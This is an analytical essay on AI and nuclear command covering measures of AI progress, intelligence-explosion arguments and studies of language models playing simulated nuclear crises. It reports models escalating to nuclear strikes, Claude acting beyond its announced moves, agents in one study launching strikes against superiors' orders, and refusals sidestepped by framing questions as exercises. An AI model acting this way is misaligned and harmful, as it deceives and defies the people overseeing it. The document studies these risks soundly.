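The dangers outside nuclear command may even strengthen the case for keeping AI out of it. Faster missiles leave less time to assess a warning, which makes it more tempting to let software assess it. Horowitz (2026) argues that a government that fears losing its second-strike capability may also be more willing to take risks with AI. If so, the pressure to bring AI into nuclear command will be greatest when governments have the least confidence in their nuclear forces, and a rule adopted beforehand might help them resist it.

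A ban on AI launch decisions would be "symbolic," as Singer says, if he is right that no government wants them. A ban on AI in warning and planning would have a practical effect, because it would stop work that American commanders have said they want to do. Singer's stronger point is that diplomats have limited time and might achieve more by restricting hypersonic weapons. But a government can keep AI out of its own nuclear command without negotiating with anyone, so it may not have to choose between the two.

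The reply is less persuasive where exclusion would make one of the other dangers worse. Disconnecting nuclear command from outside networks, as Fearon suggests, protects it from an attacker's AI and is compatible with exclusion. But a total ban would forbid defensive AI inside the disconnected network. If attackers' software became much better at breaking in, banning defensive AI could weaken the second-strike capability that makes a government willing to wait.

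## How fast AI is improving, and whether that is an intelligence explosion

How much attackers' software could improve, and how soon, depends on the pace of AI progress. One claim is that AI capability doubles about every two years. This resembles Moore's law, which Ferguson (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* as a doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, with little increase in cost. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, suggests that the AI equivalent might be a doubling every 12 to 16 months in the computing power a given sum buys. Ferguson's figures measure hardware, not what the software can do.

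### What is doubling

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how fast the inputs to AI development are growing. The computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. The world's total AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. Developers also find ways to reach the same result with less computation, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Estimates of that gain run from 1.5 times a year, for the first stage of training small models, to ten times a year for the whole process.

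Other measures track what the models can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. It measures the length of each task by timing skilled people on it. It has the model attempt the same tasks, which are mostly in software, and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

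In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is almost six doublings in 29 months, or about one every five months. At one doubling every two years, GPT-5's time horizon would have been about eight minutes. METR later found an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth, which hardly affects the comparison.

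The trend since 2024 is steeper. METR's January table implied a doubling every 89 days, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months on a stricter version of the measure that requires 80 per cent success.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
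| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per chip | about 24 months | 1.4 times |
| Computing power per dollar | 12 to 16 months | 1.7 to 2 times |
| World AI computing capacity | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Computation for training notable models | 5 to 6 months | 4 to 5 times |
| Time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time horizon, recent estimates | 3 to 4 months | 7 to 17 times |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | none | about 14 points |

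Doubling every two years is far slower than the measured trend in time horizons. It multiplies the starting value by 32 in ten years. Doubling every four months multiplies it by 8 in one year and by 32 in 20 months. Over ten years, that faster rate would produce 30 doublings, an increase of about a billion times. A one-hour horizon would grow to half a million working years of human labor, so extending the trend that far is unreasonable.

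### Why a time horizon is not a unit of intelligence

METR's longest tasks take humans only 16 hours, and METR does not trust its estimates beyond that. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) raises the deeper problem that the time horizon, like an engineer's "mean time between failures", can rise to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a model never failed at tasks of the kind METR sets. Such a model might still be unable to learn from a few examples or keep learning on the job, and another model might solve much harder problems.

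Suppose a model is equally likely to go wrong in any minute of its work. With a horizon of 16 hours, it would fail at about 4.2 per cent of one-hour tasks, and doubling the horizon to 32 hours would cut that to about 2.1 per cent. Halving the failure rate is a large gain for a user, but it does not mean the model has become twice as intelligent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score, so it doesn't rely on one set of tasks. In Epoch's recent figures, the best score rises by about 14 points a year. The index's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so a model that scores 150 is not one and a half times as capable as one that scores 100, and the index has no doubling time.

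The same test results can give very different multiples of capability, depending on how ECI points are converted. For mathematical convenience, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. On that scale, a gain of 14 points a year multiplies capability more than a millionfold, doubling it every 18 days. Cunningham and colleagues note that the choice of scale does not affect their main result. It does greatly affect headline claims about how fast AI is improving.

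Ord shows the same thing with chess. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A program that gains 120 Elo points every year improves at a steady pace on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent double every year. Whether chess programs, or AI as a whole, improve linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the choice of scale.

### Why steady doubling is not an explosion

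Growth with a very short doubling time can still be ordinary exponential growth, as long as every doubling takes the same amount of time. An intelligence explosion requires doubling times to shrink. The table compares a quantity that doubles every 24 months with one whose first doubling takes 24 months and whose later doublings each take 30 per cent less time than the one before.

| Doublings | Total growth | Time at a steady 24 months | Time if each takes 30% less |
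| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 48 months | 40.8 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 120 months | 66.6 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 240 months | 77.7 months |
| 20 | about a million times | 480 months | 79.9 months |

The shrinking doubling times form a geometric series, 24 + 16.8 + 11.76 and so on, which sums to 24 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 80 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit within that period. For the first four years, the two curves would be fairly hard to tell apart with rough measurements, and most of the growth would come in the last few months.

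Infinitely many doublings can happen by a fixed date only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. If the *n*th doubling took 24/*n* months, so that the first four took 24, 12, 8 and 6 months, the times would shrink towards zero but their sum would grow without limit. The hundredth doubling would come after about ten years, and only finitely many would have happened by any given date.

Measured progress has sped up, but it doesn't clearly follow either pattern. The doubling time for METR's horizon fell from about seven months to about three or four. Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best ECI score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year. Together, the Epoch estimates look like a single speed-up followed by a steady pace. A change in training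 methods or a surge in spending could cause that without any contribution from AI.

### Good's argument

The classic reason to expect shrinking doubling times comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people could. Good concluded, in a passage Ord quotes, that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

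Ord points out that the argument depends on repetition, which Good left implicit. The first machine designs a second, which designs a third, and each is a better designer than the last. But Good's premises do not determine how large each improvement will be or how long it will take, so they do not show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If the first machine improved on human design by 10 per cent, the second added 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, every machine would be better than its predecessor, but the total improvement would never exceed 20 per cent.

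A growth equation makes the missing assumption visible. Let I be some measure of AI capability, and t time:

dI/dt = kI^(1+e)

The left side is the speed at which capability grows, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent e stands for the strength of the feedback, meaning how much the percentage growth rate rises as capability rises. When capability doubles, the percentage growth rate changes by a factor of 2^e. There are three cases, here with capability starting at 1:

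- If e = 0, the percentage growth rate is constant. The solution is I = exp(kt), and capability doubles at regular intervals for ever.
- If e > 0, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The solution is I = 1/(1 − ekt)^(1/e), which becomes infinite at time t = 1/(ek).
- If e < 0, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the feedback loses force.

If each doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the last, e is about 0.51. With the same first doubling of 24 months, the infinite series of doublings would take about 30 years if e were 0.1, and about 290 years if e were 0.01. All three count as explosive under the equation, but only an e of 0.51 would concern the people now planning nuclear forces. Nobody can measure e to two decimal places, and small errors in it move the date when the series ends by decades.

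### Ord on the length of each round

Ord's main criticism of this equation is that it treats improvement as continuous. In reality, developers design a model, train it, test it and only then use it to help build the next one. He calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. It can be seconds when a model rewrites the software around itself, months when developers train a new model, or decades when engineers invent a new way of making chips.

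He proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls quickly towards zero. If that time has any minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit before a given date, and each makes only a finite improvement. For example, suppose every generation takes six months and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, then to about three weeks, but capability is still finite on every future date.

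This qualifies the 80-month series, in which all the doublings after the tenth would have to happen within about ten weeks. If developers needed three months to train and check a new model, they couldn't complete even one generation in that time, and progress would stop following the smooth curve before the series ended.

Growth without a minimum generation time is theoretically possible. Ord recounts a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Computer speed would grow without limit as the four-year mark approached. This example concerns the speed and quantity of research labour, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion of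 speed from an explosion of intelligence. A program that runs a thousand times faster reaches the same conclusions sooner, including any misreading of an enemy's intentions.

Ord thinks the most likely explosive path has several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each new generation of AI takes less time to develop, and the growth rate rises. Development time then reaches a floor, and growth settles at a much higher but steady exponential rate. Eventually progress levels off, perhaps because of limits on hardware, training data or model design. These limits may be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

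Ord stresses that none of this makes rapid progress safe. If AI merely made research ten times faster, each year would bring progress that would otherwise take a decade. Armed forces would have a tenth of the time to adjust, even though the curve would have no singularity. For nuclear policy, the size and timing of the speed-up matter more than whether the equation has an infinite solution.

### Thorstad's objections

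In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this would require fast growth to persist for a long time, that such growth is unusual, and that those who predict it have offered too little evidence. Rendall and colleagues consider the paper possibly one of the two strongest pieces on the sceptical side.

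One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. On this view, a smarter machine also faces harder problems, which may cancel out the advantage of its greater intelligence.

Ord explains a formula economists use to describe the same contest. Suppose AI can do research as well as people, and more efficient software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips. Let λ (lambda) stand for how much extra researchers speed up discovery, allowing for duplicated work, and β (beta) for how quickly ideas get harder to find. The e in the growth equation is then λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is larger and slows if β is larger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software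 Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could plausibly keep getting faster even if hardware stayed the same. Thorstad's point about ideas is therefore a serious reason to doubt an explosion, but it is decisive only if β is larger than λ.

He also objects that enormous growth in computing power has produced only modest, roughly linear gains in performance, as in chess. This objection is weaker than it looks because of the problem with Elo ratings, which is that the same gains are linear on one natural scale and exponential on another. But this reply also weakens the optimists' case, since they too need a scale on which to say that intelligence is exploding.

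Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential step, and AI development needs chips, electricity and money. Ord largely agrees that something will stop the growth. They leave open how capable AI would become before then. Little would change for nuclear forces if growth stopped after one more doubling, but most of Good's concern would be justified if AI first went well past human ability.

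### What AI already does for AI research

Much of the evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from the companies that build the models. Cunningham and colleagues gather the main figures. In a survey for the document that accompanied Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reports that each engineer added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

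These figures show heavy and growing use, but they measure progress poorly. An engineer with an AI assistant can produce eight times as much code without producing eight times as many useful ideas. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1 per cent or less. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI, though they believed it had made them faster. A 2026 METR survey found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure.

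Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors try to work out how large the gains would have to be. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time and study a weaker condition, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to speed up its own progress even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

Their condition holds if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each per cent of growth in research effort. They set this at 1 because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5 on their exponential scale.

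Raising the ECI score by one point takes roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, and therefore roughly 15 per cent more research effort. If the more capable model makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, that gain supplies the extra effort needed for the next point, and progress can accelerate unaided. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so the break-even test is whether that upgrade made Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

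AI probably did not speed up its own progress enough to keep that progress accelerating without more people and chips. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, when the benefit to engineers was unclear. If productivity then rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9 per cent per point, and the product of the three quantities would be about 0.6. AI would then be speeding up its own progress, but by too little to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback even weaker.

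They acknowledge that the calculation is fragile. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list has the whole process improving tenfold. Using that figure lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, which a fourfold rise in productivity would exceed. If productivity had only doubled, as the top of METR's range suggests, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point and would fall short of the threshold on either assumption. The conclusion depends on numbers that only the companies could supply, such as how much they spend on AI researchers and how fast their own algorithms improve.

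The gain per point is also probably rising, since later models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. A result above the threshold would be evidence for an explosion, but the feedback could still weaken the next year.

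### What could hold the feedback back

The most concrete obstacle to an intelligence explosion is computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work, and only about 10 per cent for the final training of its products. If testing ideas requires large experiments, a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips. Some algorithmic improvements also work only at large scale, so developers might be unable to use better ideas until they had more hardware. Adding hardware requires electricity, capital and local consent, and at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

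Improvement may also be uneven. Suppose training a model has two essential parts, each accounting for half the cost. If AI made one part 1,000 times cheaper but could not improve the other, the total cost would fall by only about half. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

They think progress is more likely to accelerate first in "narrow" abilities, meaning those used for tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A model can attempt such a task millions of times and learn from each result. Ord thinks progress might level off where no such check exists.

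This unevenness matters for nuclear command. AI could improve very quickly at hacking because it is easy to check whether a program has broken into a network. There is almost no such check on judgments of an enemy's intentions. An intelligence explosion that began in narrow abilities could make attacks on command networks much more dangerous while leaving AI's reading of a crisis about as unreliable as before. That would strengthen the case for using AI in cyber defence but do little for the case for using it in attack assessment.

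### Forecasts

Experts have moved towards shorter timelines but remain divided. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. In August 2025 METR asked a smaller group how likely it was that the growth of "effective compute", which combines hardware and algorithmic gains, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate predictions) said 8 per cent.

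Insiders tend to expect more. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60 per cent that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One article from November 2026, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, as AI speeds up research and may create a runaway loop. These forecasts are evidence of what well-informed people believe, but they don't show that the loop has started. Clark's would not imply an explosion even if it came true, because the system could still need a year and a new data centre to build its successor.

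Planners have to allow for anything from progress at about today's rate to a sudden acceleration within a few years. Present evidence shows AI improving much faster than the two-year claim suggests and doing a growing share of the work, but it does not show an intelligence explosion under way.

### Decades and months

The pace of AI improvement makes planning nuclear command systems difficult even without an intelligence explosion. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Opus 4.8 by July, while the command equipment that the United States is now buying will serve for decades. A command system that took ten years to design and install and then served for 30 would span 20 doublings even at a rate of one doubling every two years, and whatever was doubling would grow about a millionfold. At the rates METR has measured, the system's designers could not predict what AI would be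 able to do by the time the first part entered service.

A model that engineers installed and never updated would not improve as AI advances, but the attackers' tools, the rivals' sensors and the software in connected networks would. In a paper on international security, OpenAI argues that general-purpose advances have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, which its makers intended for commercial shipping, let navies determine their longitude and reach countries that had been safe from them, even though those countries' defences had not weakened. A nuclear command system could likewise still work exactly as its engineers certified 20 years earlier and no longer be safe.

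## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Rapid progress in AI would be less worrying if newer models also gave calmer advice in a crisis. Researchers have tested how language models behave by having them play national leaders in war games. The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London.

### Payne's crisis games

Payne had pairs of AI models lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

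In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own next action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Each could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. A limited nuclear strike was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would replace it with an action one to three steps higher, without the opponent knowing it was an accident.

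The table shows how often each model reached a given level in its 14 games.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert, or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne writes that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. But he counts every action numbered 450 or above, and two of those actions are threats, so actual use may have been less common. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the same percentage as signalling and threats. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports it as strikes, but notes that the study had not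 been peer-reviewed. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser actions by GPT-5.2.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. After a nuclear action of any kind, including signalling, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

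The rules of the games explain part of this escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a concession could only lose ground. The models could not make a trade like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. The scoring also did not count deaths. The games show that these models will escalate a long way when escalation wins, which is a narrower finding than the headlines suggested.

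### Deadlines and written reasoning

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40. The deadline affected GPT-5.2 most. In open-ended games it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike only once in six attempts, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline it reached that level in all eight games and won six of them. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may become very aggressive in another.

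The scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the deadline itself. In one, the enemy was about to launch and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, defeat would destroy the regime. However, a third scenario was about mining rights, which would go to whoever held more territory after 15 turns. GPT-5.2 made nuclear strikes in both of its games in that scenario, so it didn't need a threat to national survival to use the weapons.

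The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about reputation and bluffing. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but at the middle levels of escalation its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. In one game it wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened the enemy's cities in the same turn. GPT-5.2 described a series of nuclear strikes as "controlled" and limited to military targets, but an accident turned them into all-out war. Just before that, Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats.

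Payne had the models write assessments before choosing an action and fed those assessments back to them, so their reasoning could have influenced their choices. But in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often explained why its restraint was failing and then continued it anyway. So an officer who reads a sensible description of the risks in a model's answer cannot assume that its recommendation reflects those risks.

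### Earlier models and human experts

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started this line of research. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an early version of GPT-4 called GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama 2. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its rules in detail. In each game, copies of one model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. The games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each version ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for peace moves to 60 for a nuclear strike, so it would take 30 peace moves to cancel out one strike.

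All five models escalated early, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The researchers could not find a predictable pattern in the escalation. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare but occurred with most of the models. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained further on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. This suggests that such training restrains models, but one model without it is weak evidence.

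These results do not show how people would have played. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked directly for a team's decisions or had the model write out a discussion between its members. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and giving the players different backgrounds did not affect the models' play the way it would affect people's.

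The results of that study were more mixed than Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. People also escalate in war games, including those by Schneider and her colleagues described earlier. Payne's own simulation had no human players, so nobody knows whether experts under the same rules would have fired less often.

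Later research also found that models give inconsistent advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) had five models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and their advice varied far more than changes of wording could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent.

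### Changing the instructions

If models escalate because of how people set them up, a better set-up might make them escalate less. Elbaum and Panter repeated the peaceful version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, running ten games with each setting. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think privately about how to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

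A summary of research on escalation had much less effect, reducing the score by 8 per cent. Giving the model a task apparently mattered more than giving it information. With the original settings, each country used nuclear weapons an average of 0.08 times per game, or about six times in total for all countries over the ten games. With the de-escalation instruction, no country used them.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that some of the escalation is easy to remove. But it comes from one small model, the countries still escalated somewhat under every setting, and the game did not measure whether they achieved their aims. A model that always recommended restraint would get an excellent score but might be a poor adviser to a country under attack.

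Instructions can also fail or have unintended effects. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Nuclear Deployed!* that AI agents in simulated high-stakes decisions sometimes violated their instructions and their superiors' commands. Fujimoto and Benz report that these violations included launching nuclear strikes against orders.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country that could destroy a defenceless opponent and win at no risk. Each model made one decision per run, with 30 runs for each combination of three scenarios and four languages. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs.

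To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The seemingly harmless instruction to do all its analysis in English had therefore raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. The Japanese reasoning contained more moral language, although the prompt had none. Moral language also went with fewer launches in the original English runs, where Claude launched in one of the 13 runs in which it used moral words and in 11 of the other 17. A military that had tested the model under one set of instructions would know little about how it behaved under another.

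### One model in three tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions and found much less escalation. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models answered each of 9,514 versions of the questions five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

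No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option increased the share of nuclear answers by at most about eight percentage points. The choice of country made more difference. When North Korea was the decision-maker, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear threats or strikes, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

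All three recent studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. When Touchent's game was played in English, it launched every time, even when its country was already winning. In Payne's games it moved between restraint and nuclear strikes, but never chose all-out war. These results don't contradict one another, because the tests differ in the model's goal, whether the enemy could retaliate and how many turns the model played. GPT-5.2 therefore has no single rate of nuclear use, and a headline percentage depends as much on the game as on the model.

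The answer options given to the models also affect the results. Jensen and colleagues found that Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control 69 per cent of the time when the only choices were to cooperate or not. In a follow-up with all eight models, the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. Some of the apparent hostility to arms control probably came from the lack of a middle option.

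### From a game to advice

No nuclear-armed government has said it will give a language model the role it plays in these games. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use. Payne told Axios, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists, and he says militaries already use such models.

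Models may also treat the games as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, with a made-up resource called oranium, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. In a real crisis, such refusals might make models safer than they appear in the games. But an officer could avoid a refusal by calling the question an exercise, and military planning consists largely of exercises. Refusals were rare in the tests by Jensen and colleagues, which named real countries and asked for a recommendation.

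The games are more relevant to advice than to launch decisions. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer at the US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the model often suggests nuclear threats, one could reach a commander as one of several options on a slide, possibly with no sign that it came from a model.

Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, some answers involved nuclear weapons and others did not. This inconsistency makes it more likely that some officer will receive a nuclear recommendation. Suppose ten officers put one question to a model that recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one officer gets that recommendation is about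 89 per cent. An organisation could detect the inconsistency by asking repeatedly and comparing the answers, but an officer in a hurry would probably ask once. The harm would then depend on how far people trusted the answer.

### Whether better models escalate less

The earliest results were fairly encouraging because some more capable models escalated less than weaker ones. In the 2024 games, GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive, and The Decoder named Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as the risk-takers, not the more capable GPT-4. In a 2025 study that Elbaum and Panter summarise, a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But these models came from different companies and had different safety training, so capability may not explain the differences.

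Xu and colleagues, however, found that stronger reasoning abilities often increased the risk of catastrophic decisions. A model that reasons better may be better at working out that a nuclear strike would achieve the goal it was given.

Touchent allows a closer comparison because it tested several models from the same company. The table shows how often they launched in English. Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models and Opus the largest, and Gemini Pro is more capable than Gemini Flash.

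| Model | Country losing badly | Evenly matched | Country winning easily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |

Launch rates do not fall steadily as capability rises. Sonnet is more capable than Haiku and launched far more often. Opus, the most capable of the three, launched almost every time its country would otherwise have lost, and never in other cases. Gemini Pro launched less often than the less capable Gemini model only when its country was already winning. Opus and Gemini Pro seem more selective than the weaker models about when a strike is worthwhile, rather than more opposed to nuclear war. Touchent limited how much these models could reason before answering, so the table may not show what they would do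 without that limit.

A more consistent model could still give bad advice. Jensen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation, with all five answers agreeing 72 per cent of the time. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. A consistent model is easier to test, but if it has a bad tendency, every office that uses it will get the same bad advice.

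These results don't suggest that progress will make models either safe advisers or steadily more aggressive. Developers have since replaced all the models in the table, and nobody can infer from it how their successors would behave. A government that used language models near nuclear decisions would have to test every new version, using the government's own instructions and language.

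## False alarms and how people treat machine warnings

A human in the loop can stop a mistaken launch only by recognising that the machine is wrong. American and Soviet officers have had to do this several times, and no false warning has led to a nuclear launch. In most cases people checked the warning against another sensor, though popular accounts often credit one officer's intuition.

### Four false alarms

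On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system reported a Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to declassified documents on false warnings, says in one sentence that people quickly understood the report to be false. The political scientist Nathan Orlando gives a more dramatic account, quoted by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, in which the warning put the probability of an attack at 99.9 per cent. Even in that account, before NORAD had informed the president, the radar station explained that the moon was rising over Norway, and nobody had to defy an order.

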